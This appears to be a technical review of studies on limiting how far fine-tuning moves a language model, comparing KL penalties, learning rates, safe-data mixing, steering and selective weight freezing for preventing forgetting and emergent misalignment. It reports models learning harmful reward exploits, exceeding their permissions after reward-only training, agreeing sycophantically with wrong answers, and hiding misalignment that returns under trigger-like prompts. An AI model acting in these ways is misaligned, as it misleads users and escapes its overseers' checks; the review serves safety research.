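Limiting a distance is useful only if that distance rises with the damage a developer wants to prevent. Several research groups have fine-tuned many models and checked which distance from the starting model best predicts forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. KL divergence predicts forgetting almost perfectly in a small image classifier, where distances between weights or activations do much worse, but it predicts forgetting less reliably in language models.

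### Little forgetting without a penalty

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and code. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot model with 7 billion parameters, to pick up a can, and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. The reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with each method, using different settings, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and forgetting.

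Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new task and barely changed scores on old ones. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy, but the model lost old abilities, most sharply in maths. Reinforcement learning evidently works as an anchor even when its objective has no anchoring term.

### Comparing the distances

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues needed hundreds of fully trained models. Language models would have been too expensive, so they used a three-layer network that had learned to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In their digit task, ParityMNIST, any digit of the right parity counts as correct, so "0" and "8" are also correct answers for a picture of a 4. They fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

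For each distance they fitted a quadratic curve to the results. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

| Distance from the starting model | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Activation change (L2) | 0.55 |
| Activation change (L1) | 0.52 |
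| Weight change (L1) | 0.34 |

The Fisher-weighted distance is close to what elastic weight consolidation penalises. It predicted forgetting poorly even though the researchers computed the Fisher matrix on inputs from the old task, which the KL measurements didn't use. One likely reason is that it approximates the change in outputs only near the starting weights. The learning rates differed by a factor of more than 300, so some networks probably moved too far from those weights for the approximation to hold.

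All these figures come from the small network. For the language models, the same kind of curve with forward KL had an R² of 0.71.

### Choosing the nearest solution

ParityMNIST has many perfect solutions, and some are much closer to the starting model than others. Suppose that, for a picture of an even digit, the starting model gives each of the five even digits a probability of 16% and each odd digit 4%. A model that always answers "0" for even-digit pictures is accurate on them, and its reverse KL from the starting model is log(1/0.16) = 1.83. A model that gives each even digit 20% is equally accurate, but its reverse KL is log(1/0.8) = 0.22.

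More generally, if the reference p₀ answers correctly with probability a, every fully accurate model p satisfies

KL(p ‖ p₀) = log(1/a) + KL(p ‖ p₀ restricted to correct answers).

The task requires a movement of log(1/a). Any further movement is among equally correct answers. For the model that always answers "0", the task requires 0.22 of the total 1.83, and the remaining 1.61 is movement among correct answers.

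Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether avoiding the unnecessary movement reduces forgetting. For each picture, they calculated which mixture of correct labels was closest to the starting model's probabilities, and drew the training labels from that mixture. Supervised training on these "oracle" labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, supervised training on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between new-task performance and forgetting. Supervised training is therefore not harmful in itself, but its usual labels can be far from what the starting model would have output.

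This is encouraging for anchoring, because when many solutions fit equally well, a moderate pull can select one nearer the reference model with little loss of task performance. In the two-coordinate model, the task had a single best solution, so a strong pull always reduced performance. Written demonstrations probably leave plenty of room for a nearer solution, since they teach a particular wording and format along with the correct answer. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows, in a simple classifier, that fitting the style of correct examples can change decisions the model had already learned. But no anchor can reduce log(1/a) without also reducing accuracy.

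### Why reinforcement learning stays close

Training is on-policy when the model learns from answers it has just produced. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues compared two on-policy methods with two that trained on fixed answers from elsewhere. In each pair, one method used only correct answers and the other also used incorrect ones. Models trained with either on-policy method forgot less, so the benefit came from learning from their own fresh answers, not from learning what to avoid.

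Their theorem explains why this might happen. With rewards of 0 and 1, keeping only the correct answers from a model's samples gives the nearest fully accurate distribution. The model then fits that distribution, and the process repeats with new samples. Under the theorem's conditions, this converges to the fully accurate model with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model. Training with a KL penalty and β close to zero has the same optimum, but this process uses no penalty.

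Neural networks do not generally meet those conditions. The proof also assumes that the model fits the accepted answers almost completely in each round, whereas an ordinary gradient step fits them only partly. To see the difference, take a model with one adjustable score per answer. It starts with 40% on a common correct answer, 10% on a rare correct answer and 50% on a wrong one. Following the exact gradient until accuracy reaches 99% gives the second row below:

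| Model with 99% accuracy | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Reverse KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest possible | 79% | 20% | 0.64 |
| Policy gradient | 96% | 3% | 0.76 |
| Supervised, common answer only | 99% | 0% | 0.86 |
| Supervised, rare answer only | 0% | 99% | 2.23 |

Policy gradient training ends up near the closest solution but not at it, because it reinforces correct answers the model already gives often. Supervised training can end up nearly as close or much further away, depending on the answers in the data.

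### A less regular relation in language models

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge, supervised fine-tuning raised its score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tests by 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tests. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their experiments.

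The correlation between forward KL and forgetting was only 0.52 (R² = 0.27), partly because it pooled 18 runs from two small models and three tasks with very different KL scales. After reinforcement learning on the arithmetic puzzle, the Llama model had a KL of 71 and had forgotten nothing. After supervised training on general knowledge, one Qwen model had a KL of only 3 and had lost 14 points. If we take the logarithm of the KL and compare each run only with others on the same model and task, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.80. Each KL estimate also uses just 100 examples, which adds noise.

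Even the 0.80 mostly reflects the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised training. Chen and colleagues ran two kinds of supervised training, one on answers from a 70-billion-parameter model and one on correct answers that the starting model had written itself. The model with the larger KL forgot more in only two of the six comparisons between these two kinds.

Training on the model's own correct answers worked surprisingly badly. These answers are sampled from the starting model, so they come from the nearest fully accurate distribution, much like the oracle labels. Yet the models trained on them lost up to 34.6 points and moved at least seven times as far in KL as the models trained by reinforcement learning. This is probably because the researchers sampled only five answers per prompt and reused them, so training fitted those particular answers instead of the distribution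 they came from. Most of the forgetting disappeared when the researchers generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) retested the relation between KL and forgetting on models fine-tuned on news or biomedical documents. Across eight combinations of model, documents and test, the correlation ranged from −0.55 to +0.54. With only six runs in each combination, correlations of this size could easily be chance, so the experiment neither confirms nor refutes the relation.

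### On-policy data or a lower learning rate?

Two later studies suggest that much of the forgetting blamed on supervised training comes from the settings used. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on tool use with two different learning rates and batch sizes. The run with the lower learning rate and smaller batch size scored 1.03 points less on tool use but kept 9.27 points more on earlier abilities. They also repeated the general-knowledge experiment on Llama-3.1-8B with different settings, and supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task while losing essentially no performance on other tasks.

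In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small models to imitate larger ones, separately varying the learning rate and which model wrote the answers. Average scores on unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at five times that rate. Which model wrote the answers mattered much less than the learning rate.

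These results are evidence against the idea that a model must learn from its own answers to avoid forgetting. KL could still predict forgetting, because a low learning rate over a fixed number of passes also acts as an anchor. On-policy training may still be less sensitive to badly chosen settings, as Joshi and colleagues found for self-distillation. In this method, from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), a copy of the model that can see a demonstration guides the model's own attempts. But generating new answers throughout training takes a lot of compute, so a developer should probably try a lower learning rate first.

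### Which prompts to measure on

KL on the new task seems an odd predictor of damage to old ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that it predicts this damage only when the old and new prompts are similar. They trained models that handle images and text on a sequence of recent, unfamiliar tasks, and reinforcement learning caused a great deal of forgetting. A KL penalty on the current task did not prevent this and made new tasks harder to learn.

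They prove that the loss of reward on an old task is at most

B √(HD/2),

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average forward KL per token on the *old* task's prompts. If HD is 0.02 nats, for example, accuracy on the old task can fall by at most 10 percentage points.

The choice of inputs also affects how well activation distance predicts forgetting. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) compared adapters with a method that stores new learning in a separate memory. In one experiment, the memory method changed the model's internal representations of general text by 6.1%, compared with 30.3% for one type of adapter, yet it caused more forgetting of the earlier tasks. Changes measured on the earlier tasks' own inputs did track the forgetting. Activation distance may therefore predict forgetting better than its R² of about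 0.55 suggests, if a developer measures it on the right prompts.

### Does the relation hold for safety?

*RL's Razor* measured capabilities, not values. The averages in *Retaining by Doing* include two tests of refusals and resistance to manipulative prompts, but the 0.52 correlation is for the average over all tests.

In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) gave extra safety training to Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and a Mistral model, then fine-tuned them on school maths problems with a wide range of settings. Safety scores fell as the KL per token grew, and larger models lost less. This extends the link between KL and forgetting to safety, but more aggressive settings increase every kind of distance, so the experiment doesn't show that KL is the best one to limit. *DataShield* (2026) measured KL on harmful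 requests instead, and found that it stayed very small in models fine-tuned on harmless examples that posed little risk to safety.

Values may also be more fragile than the average ability. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning did the most damage to skills the model had gained after pretraining, such as following instructions. Across tasks, the correlation between how much a skill had improved after pretraining and how much it declined with fine-tuning was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth. Developers also train models to refuse requests after pretraining, so a small average loss on general benchmarks could mask a larger loss of safety.

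On-policy training can also protect values by reinforcing only behaviour that the model already produces. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) trained models in a setting where they could earn reward through harmful exploits. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training learned to do so, while safety-trained models of the same size mostly did not. This protection fails if the reference model sometimes misbehaves and the reward favours that misbehaviour. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), a model initially completed tasks without exceeding its permissions in 72.9% of attempts. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only task performance, this rate fell to 25.0%. Training from the same starting point with a penalty for violations instead raised the rate from 72.9% to 91.7%.

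## Experiments on emergent misalignment: values kept and learning lost

Emergent misalignment is a hard test for an anchor, because the training data push the model toward bad behaviour. In experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, a KL penalty prevented about 90% of the misalignment. But the models also learned less from the data, and on one harmless task they learned nothing.

### Four flawed datasets

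Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on four datasets, each with 6,000 flawed answers. One dataset was the insecure code from Betley and colleagues, and the other three gave subtly harmful advice on legal, medical and security questions. The penalty was the KL divergence from the original model, weighted by λ = 0.1 and computed on the same flawed examples.

The researchers then asked each model open-ended questions unrelated to its training. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They also asked held-out questions on the trained subject to see how much of the flawed behaviour each model had learned. This matters because a penalty that stops a model from learning bad medical advice may also stop it from learning something useful.

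| Training data | General misalignment, no penalty | General misalignment, KL | Flawed answers on trained subject, no penalty | Flawed answers on trained subject, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty cut general misalignment by 90% to 92% and the trained behaviour by 31% to 62%. The pattern was similar in a model with 32 billion parameters, where average general misalignment fell from 30.3% to 2.8% and the trained behaviour from 44.4% to 18.7%. All these figures come from single runs. The paper gives two results for legal advice at the same setting, 2.2% and 3.0%, so chance variation is probably small compared with the fall from 25%.

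Other values of λ gave these results:

| λ | Code, general | Code, trained subject | Medical, general | Medical, trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 51.6% | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 52.5% | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 0.5% | 50.2% | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 25.7% | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

For code, λ = 0.03 removed 87% of the general misalignment and barely reduced the trained behaviour. For medical advice, the same λ removed only about half of the misalignment, and removing 90% meant losing almost a third of what the model would otherwise have learned.

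On both datasets, general misalignment fell before the trained behaviour did. This is a little odd, because the penalty applied only to the training prompts and not to the general questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a finding that may explain it. Models fine-tuned on insecure code master the task before they become broadly misaligned, so anything that limits training should prevent most of the misalignment before it harms task performance. Training GPT-4o at 3% of the original learning rate removed 76.5% of its misalignment and preserved 97.7% of its task performance. Kaczér and colleagues used one learning rate for all their runs on flawed data, so their results don't show whether a KL penalty works better than a lower learning rate.

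### Three harmless tasks

If a fine-tuning service applied a KL penalty by default, most of the affected customers would have harmless data. To estimate how much the penalty would hinder learning in such cases, Kaczér and colleagues designed a task called OpSwap, in which the model simplifies arithmetic expressions whose operators have new meanings. In the first version, + and × swap meanings, so 4 + 2 equals 8. The second version also swaps − and ÷, and the third gives each of the four operators the meaning of another. A control version keeps ordinary arithmetic.

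Models fine-tuned without the KL penalty scored 30% to 38% on the three altered versions. Models trained with it scored 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training. But on ordinary arithmetic, the model trained with the penalty scored higher than the one trained without it (48.2% against 37.0%). The two-coordinate model predicted this pattern, in which a shared pull does little harm on familiar tasks and a great deal on unfamiliar ones.

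The second task was reading comprehension in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model scored zero before fine-tuning, 41.60% after plain fine-tuning, and 44.55% after fine-tuning with the KL penalty. The 44.55% comes from a single run, but the gain is probably real, because plain fine-tuning averaged 40.7% over five further runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

The penalty may help with Faroese and block arithmetic because the target answers differ in how probable they are under the reference model. The Faroese answers are phrases copied from a passage, and the score counts only exact matches, so the untrained model's zero may mean that it answered in the wrong form, not that it couldn't read the text. If so, the reference already gave the right words a reasonable probability, and a mild pull toward it reduced overfitting. But a model that knows arithmetic gives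 almost no probability to 4 + 2 = 8, so a pull toward the reference blocks learning that answer.

The third test used reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Before training, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 66.3% of the test problems. It solved 90.7% after training without a penalty and 87.7% with β = 0.1. These are averages over three runs, and the runs without a penalty had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Stronger penalties clearly reduced accuracy, to 78.3% with β = 0.3 and 61.3% with β = 1, which is below the model's accuracy before training.

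### Why the model failed to learn the new arithmetic

The failure on OpSwap could have come from the reference model's low probability for the new answers or from a penalty that was stronger than its coefficient suggests. The formulas for KL penalties help distinguish between these explanations. They assume that training is complete and that the task loss and the penalty are averaged in the same way.

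In the earlier calculation with λ = 0.1, the trained answer had a probability of 91% under a forward penalty, and 69% under a reverse penalty if its reference probability was one in a million. If its reference probability is one in a billion, the reverse penalty lowers that to 48%. OpSwap problems take up to three steps. If the reference model would get all three wrong, the chance of following the training data at every step is 75%, 33% or 11%, respectively. A model that would otherwise score 35% would then score about 26%, 11% or 4%.

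So even an extremely confident reference model doesn't fully explain a score of zero, but the scale of the penalty might. The paper doesn't specify whether it sums or averages the KL over the tokens of an answer. If an answer has 50 tokens, and the code averages the task loss but sums the KL, then λ = 0.1 acts like λ = 5. Even a forward penalty would then leave the trained answer with a probability of only 17% at each step, or less than 1% over three steps.

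The medical results fit that explanation poorly. Medical answers are usually much longer than arithmetic ones, so a summed penalty should have suppressed the trained behaviour even more in the medical case, but the model kept 69% of it. Incomplete training could also have contributed, since the formulas describe only the optimum.

The result shows that a coefficient chosen on one kind of data can be far too strong for another. The paper reports no other values of λ for OpSwap, so it's unclear whether a weaker KL penalty would also block the new arithmetic. A run with λ = 0.03 would be especially informative, because that strength barely affected what the models learned from the flawed datasets.

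### The same penalty on ordinary data

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how a KL penalty affects accidental drift. They fine-tuned two 3-billion-parameter models on correct solutions to maths or programming problems, adding a reverse-KL penalty computed on the same data. They measured changes in 15 aspects of alignment, including truthfulness, flattery, power-seeking and acceptance of correction. Many of the tests have several parts, which gave 112 comparisons with the original models.

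| Penalty coefficient | Average change from the original model | Comparisons with a clear shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 points | 32 of 112 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 of 112 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 points | 27 of 112 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 points | 13 of 112 |

A coefficient of 0.1 reduced the average change by only 19%, and a coefficient of 0.5 roughly halved it. These coefficients may not be on the same scale as those of Kaczér and colleagues. The average ignores the direction of each change, so random errors can't cancel out, and part of the remaining change is measurement noise. Each setting had only one run.

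The penalty also reversed improvements. In a wider comparison of four models fine-tuned without a penalty, 28 of the 60 changes were for the better and 30 for the worse. The penalty shrinks both kinds of change, so it can bring back flattery that fine-tuning had reduced.

Elcock and colleagues are less optimistic about early stopping than *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* is, because they found that a model can drift substantially by the time it has learned the task. During maths training, for example, one model's score for following precise instructions had dropped by 7.4 points at the first checkpoint and by 11.8 points at the end. The findings are compatible because the insecure-code experiments concern broad misalignment, whereas a maths dataset written in a fixed style can directly teach a model to ignore formatting instructions.

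### A penalty on separate examples

The KL penalties discussed so far apply to the training examples, where the model is supposed to change. *Selective Generalization* (July 2025) instead computes the KL penalty on a small, separate set of alignment examples. The model can then change its answers to the task prompts as long as its answers to the alignment prompts stay the same. In the two-coordinate model, this is an attempt to set separate anchoring strengths for task and values.

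The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers to protect its alignment. They compared a KL penalty on these examples with several other methods, such as adding the examples to the training data. They set a stricter standard for alignment than Kaczér and colleagues, counting an answer as misaligned if the judge scored it below 80 out of 100. They chose this threshold because the original model never scored below it.

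Adding the examples without extra weight slightly lowered general alignment. Giving them more weight improved alignment, but the model learned less of the medical behaviour. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs between alignment and learning. Longer training with the KL penalty improved its trade-off further, though no method avoided the trade-off completely.

The large gap between the KL penalty and the added examples is puzzling, because a forward-KL penalty is mathematically equivalent to adding the reference model's own answers to the training data. When a reader raised this point in the comments on the post, one of the researchers replied that the 300 answers did not come from the model they were training. The added examples therefore trained the model to answer like another source, while the KL penalty kept its answers close to its original ones. The 300 answers also came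 from a dataset of paired comparisons, and some of the preferred ones were good only relative to the alternative.

The amount of information each method provides may also matter. An added example gives the model one answer to imitate, which it can memorise. A KL penalty compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens with the reference model's at every position, so memorising a single answer isn't enough to keep the penalty low. This should help most when there are only 300 examples.

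In earlier work that Kaczér and colleagues discuss, a KL penalty confined a model's misalignment to the subject it was trained on, but after a little more training without the penalty, the misalignment spread to other subjects. A developer who uses the penalty therefore can't count on the protection lasting if customers fine-tune the model again.

### How close the examples must be

The second experiment in *Selective Generalization* concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The researchers trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked the model to confirm it. The model got better at maths, including a related operation that did not appear in the data. It also learned to confirm wrong answers about maths, capital cities and medicine, even on questions it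 answered correctly when asked directly.

The alignment examples showed an assistant correcting false claims about capital cities. A KL penalty on these examples gave promising results, as did a penalty on changes in the model's activations. Gradient projection gave the best trade-off. It removes the part of each training step that lies along the gradient of the loss on the alignment examples. The results varied widely across six runs, so this ranking is tentative.

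Alignment examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that subject, but examples from more distant subjects did not.

The researchers studied this further with a toy task, in which they taught a Gemma model to name a colour when given a number and a trigger word. The trigger words came from seven categories of 15 words each, including animals, foods, positive emotions, negative emotions and random strings of characters. The model learned the rule with 100% accuracy. The researchers then fine-tuned it on positive emotions alone, with the colours changed. It learned the new colours, but its accuracy on every other category fell to zero.

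To prevent this, they added examples from one other category to the fine-tuning data. With a single trigger word, such as one food, the model usually gave the right colours for that word but not for other foods. With five words from a category, accuracy rose for the rest of that category and, for most categories, elsewhere too. Negative emotions were the hardest to protect, since accuracy on them improved slowly as examples were added and the benefit rarely spread. Random strings were the easiest, since one string restored much of the lost accuracy on unseen triggers.

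How similar the new task is to the behaviour at risk therefore matters too. Negative emotions are similar in meaning to positive ones, so the model had trouble changing its answers for one and not the other. Random strings are very different from both, though they also followed a different colour rule from the start, which may have made them easier to separate. For an aligned model, this suggests that training on persuasive writing would put honesty at greater risk than training on algebra, and that protecting honesty during the persuasive writing training would take more examples and more closely matched ones.

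The toy experiment added examples to the training data instead of using a KL penalty, so it is only indirect evidence about anchoring. But a KL penalty on separate prompts has the same basic limitation as added examples, since it doesn't directly constrain the model on other prompts.

### Alternatives to a KL penalty

Kaczér and colleagues also tested several alternatives on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The first three columns of figures below are averages over the four flawed datasets.

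| Method | General misalignment | Incoherent general answers | Flawed answers on trained subject | Redefined operators | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 30–38% | 41.6% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 0–1% | 44.6% |
| Activation penalty (LDIFS) | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | 29–38% | 39.5% |
| 5% safe data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 29–38% | 40.9% |
| 5% selected safe data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 33–38% | 40.3% |
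| Persona-vector steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 32–39% | 48.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 34–38% | 43.0% |

The activation penalty, LDIFS, had almost no effect on either general misalignment or the trained behaviour at any strength the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 1. That suggests the penalty was too weak to constrain the model, so the test is weak evidence about activation penalties in general. The activation penalty that Alssum and colleagues tested worked well on harmless data.

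More targeted activation penalties may also do better. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalise only increases in a small set of internal features that they had linked to misalignment. Averaged over six subjects, a penalty coefficient of 13,000 reduced emergent misalignment by 93% and the trained behaviour by only 4%. They report a better trade-off than with KL penalties, steering or inoculation prompting, although misalignment can return if training continues long enough.

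### Mixing in safe data

Interleaving means mixing ordinary, harmless instructions and answers into the training data. Adding 5% more data in this way nearly eliminated general misalignment, left the trained behaviour intact and had little effect on the harmless tasks. The main weakness of interleaving was that adding 50% more data raised the share of incoherent answers to general questions above 25% on three of the four flawed datasets.

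Kaczér and colleagues largely fixed this by choosing the examples on which aligned and misaligned models differ most in how well they predict the answer, then removing refusals. This requires training a few misaligned models first, but a service can reuse the selected examples for every customer. The researchers consider it the best method they tested. It was less effective on the 32-billion-parameter model, where 4.5% of general answers were still misaligned with 5% selected data, compared with 2.8% with the KL penalty. Raising the share of selected data to 50% reduced this to 0.3%.

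They also tried safe data with answers written by the model they were about to train. Training on this data is close to applying a forward-KL penalty on those prompts. With 5% of this data, the larger model had about as much general misalignment as with ordinary safe data (5.1% against 5.2%), but far fewer incoherent answers (1.8% against 7.4%). So the source of the answers affects coherence, but may not explain the whole advantage of the KL penalty in *Selective Generalization*.

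### Steering and inoculation

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. In persona-vector steering, the researchers add an "evil" vector to the activations during training and remove it afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes methods of this kind as giving the optimiser an alternative explanation for the bad behaviour in the data. The vector already makes the flawed answers more likely, so the weights don't have to change as much to produce them.

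Steering had the lowest general misalignment in the table, but it also weakened the trained behaviour, cutting the 32-billion-parameter model's share of flawed answers on medical questions from 64% to 3%. It also harmed reinforcement learning. With a steering strength of 5, the model solved 38.3% of the GSM8K problems, far fewer than before training. Unlike supervised training, where the answers are fixed, reinforcement learning requires the model to write its own answers while the vector distorts its activations. The steered models produced hardly any correct answers during training, so the algorithm had little to reward.

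Inoculation prompting applies the same principle with words instead of a vector. The researchers put an instruction such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant" before each training example and leave it out when they use the model. This worked poorly with the smaller model but reduced average general misalignment from 30.3% to 4.5% with the larger one. It also left learning on the three harmless tasks intact, though they tested this only on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. A variant in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which starts the inoculation in an earlier phase of training, reduced misalignment outside the trained subject from 41% to 17%. The variant did about as well there as inoculation prompting, but worse within the trained subject.

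### Misalignment that standard questions miss

Low misalignment scores on general questions can be misleading. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat data. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, at most 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25.0% when a system prompt told the model to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the code data. With only 20% insecure code, the rate under that prompt was still 22.3%, so the harmless data had mostly taught the model to limit its misalignment to prompts resembling the code data.

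Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. The inoculation prompt itself brought the misalignment back, and so did harmless prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt restores more of the suppressed behaviour when it puts the model into an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produces, and that this similarity is a better predictor than wording alone. Dubiński and colleagues found less of this hidden misalignment when the model wrote the training answers itself, or when answers from another source included written reasoning.

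They did not test KL penalties. A penalty on the training examples might leave less hidden misalignment than interleaved data does, because it limits how much the model changes on the kind of prompt that triggers the misalignment. A penalty on separate alignment examples lacks this advantage and could well have the same weakness as interleaving. Until someone runs the experiment, a developer who uses either penalty should also test the model on prompts that imitate the fine-tuning data.

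## Anchoring only the directions, layers or tokens that carry safety

The KL penalty that prevented most emergent misalignment also stopped a model from learning redefined arithmetic. Selective anchors try to avoid this problem by constraining only the parts of a model that carry safety. Some do this well, though the best-tested ones protect refusals. A weak uniform anchor sometimes works almost as well.

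### Safe LoRA

One clue to where safety lies is the difference between a chat model and the base model from which its developers trained it. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, compute this difference for each layer,

V = W_aligned − W_base.

After an ordinary LoRA run, Safe LoRA replaces a layer's update ΔW with CΔW, where C = VVᵀ/‖V‖ and V is the layer's aligned weights minus its unaligned weights. It does this only where ΔW and CΔW point in sufficiently different directions, which it treats as a sign that the update has departed from alignment. The method needs only those two sets of weights, with no data or extra training. About 11% of the layers needed correcting in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

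C multiplies each output direction of an update by s²/‖V‖, where s measures how far alignment training moved the weights in that direction. A true projection would instead keep some directions in full and delete the rest. If ‖V‖ is 4, an update keeps 25% of its size in directions where s = 1 and 0.25% where s = 0.1. So in the layers it corrects, Safe LoRA can pull the model most of the way back to the reference, and it pulls least in the directions that alignment training changed most.

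Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) compared Safe LoRA with their own method in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*. They scored safety by the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse, averaged over plain requests and three kinds of disguised ones.

| Model and task | Not refused, plain LoRA | Not refused, Safe LoRA | Accuracy, plain LoRA | Accuracy, Safe LoRA |
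|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, school maths | 25.9% | 8.3% | 36.2% | 31.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, news classification | 7.5% | 5.7% | 92.8% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, harder maths | 8.2% | 6.3% | 24.8% | 23.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harder maths | 5.8% | 3.9% | 25.3% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with added safety training, school maths | 47.5% | 10.3% | 57.2% | 48.4% |

Safe LoRA made every model in the table safer and less accurate, as it did in the tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues. It did especially poorly on news, losing 9.6 points of accuracy for a 1.8-point gain in safety. Lisa, whose proximal term resists movement in every weight equally, did better on both measures there (4.6% not refused, 90.8% accuracy). On school maths, though, Lisa's accuracy was only 14.4%, less than half of Safe LoRA's. The two-coordinate example predicts roughly this pattern for easy and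 demanding tasks.

### WSR-Tune

Freezing the individual weights that matter most for safety may not work well if safety depends on combinations of weights. Kim and colleagues therefore change the coordinates first. Their method, WSR-Tune, has four steps:

1. Run harmful prompts with safe refusals through the model and record the inputs h that reach each weight matrix W.
2. Find the main directions of those inputs, which are the eigenvectors of the sum of hhᵀ. Put them in the columns of a matrix U and rewrite the weights as W̃ = WU.
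3. Measure how strongly the loss on the refusals responds to each entry of W̃, and freeze the most sensitive 10%.
4. Train the remaining entries on the new task.

This sets w to 1 for the frozen entries and 0 for the others. Freezing an entry of W̃ prevents one output of the layer from changing its response to one input direction, which usually constrains a combination of many ordinary weights. Finding U took about ten minutes for Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 39 minutes for the fine-tuning.

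The results on school maths were:

| Method | Harmful requests not refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Lisa (with LoRA) | 10.0% | 14.4% |
| Freezing important weights, original coordinates | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| WSR-Tune, 1% frozen | 6.8% | 38.8% |
| WSR-Tune, 10% frozen | 6.9% | 39.0% |
| WSR-Tune, 50% frozen | 5.1% | 37.8% |

Lisa is the closest method to a uniform anchor in this comparison, although it also trains on safety examples. WSR-Tune was safer and far more accurate than Lisa. But freezing weights in their original coordinates achieved 84% of WSR-Tune's safety gain and slightly higher accuracy than WSR-Tune, so changing coordinates added little here. Changing coordinates helped much more in a test on a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, where the model failed to refuse 53.8% of harmful requests after full fine-tuning, 34.0% when 10% of the original weights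 were frozen, and 14.7% with WSR-Tune.

The fraction frozen makes little difference between 1% and 20%, which helps a developer who doesn't know how strongly to anchor. The choice of what to freeze has a large effect. After training with SN-Tune, an earlier method that freezes a small set of "safety neurons", Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed to refuse 54.4% of harmful requests, compared with 9.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. It isn't clear why SN-Tune did so badly.

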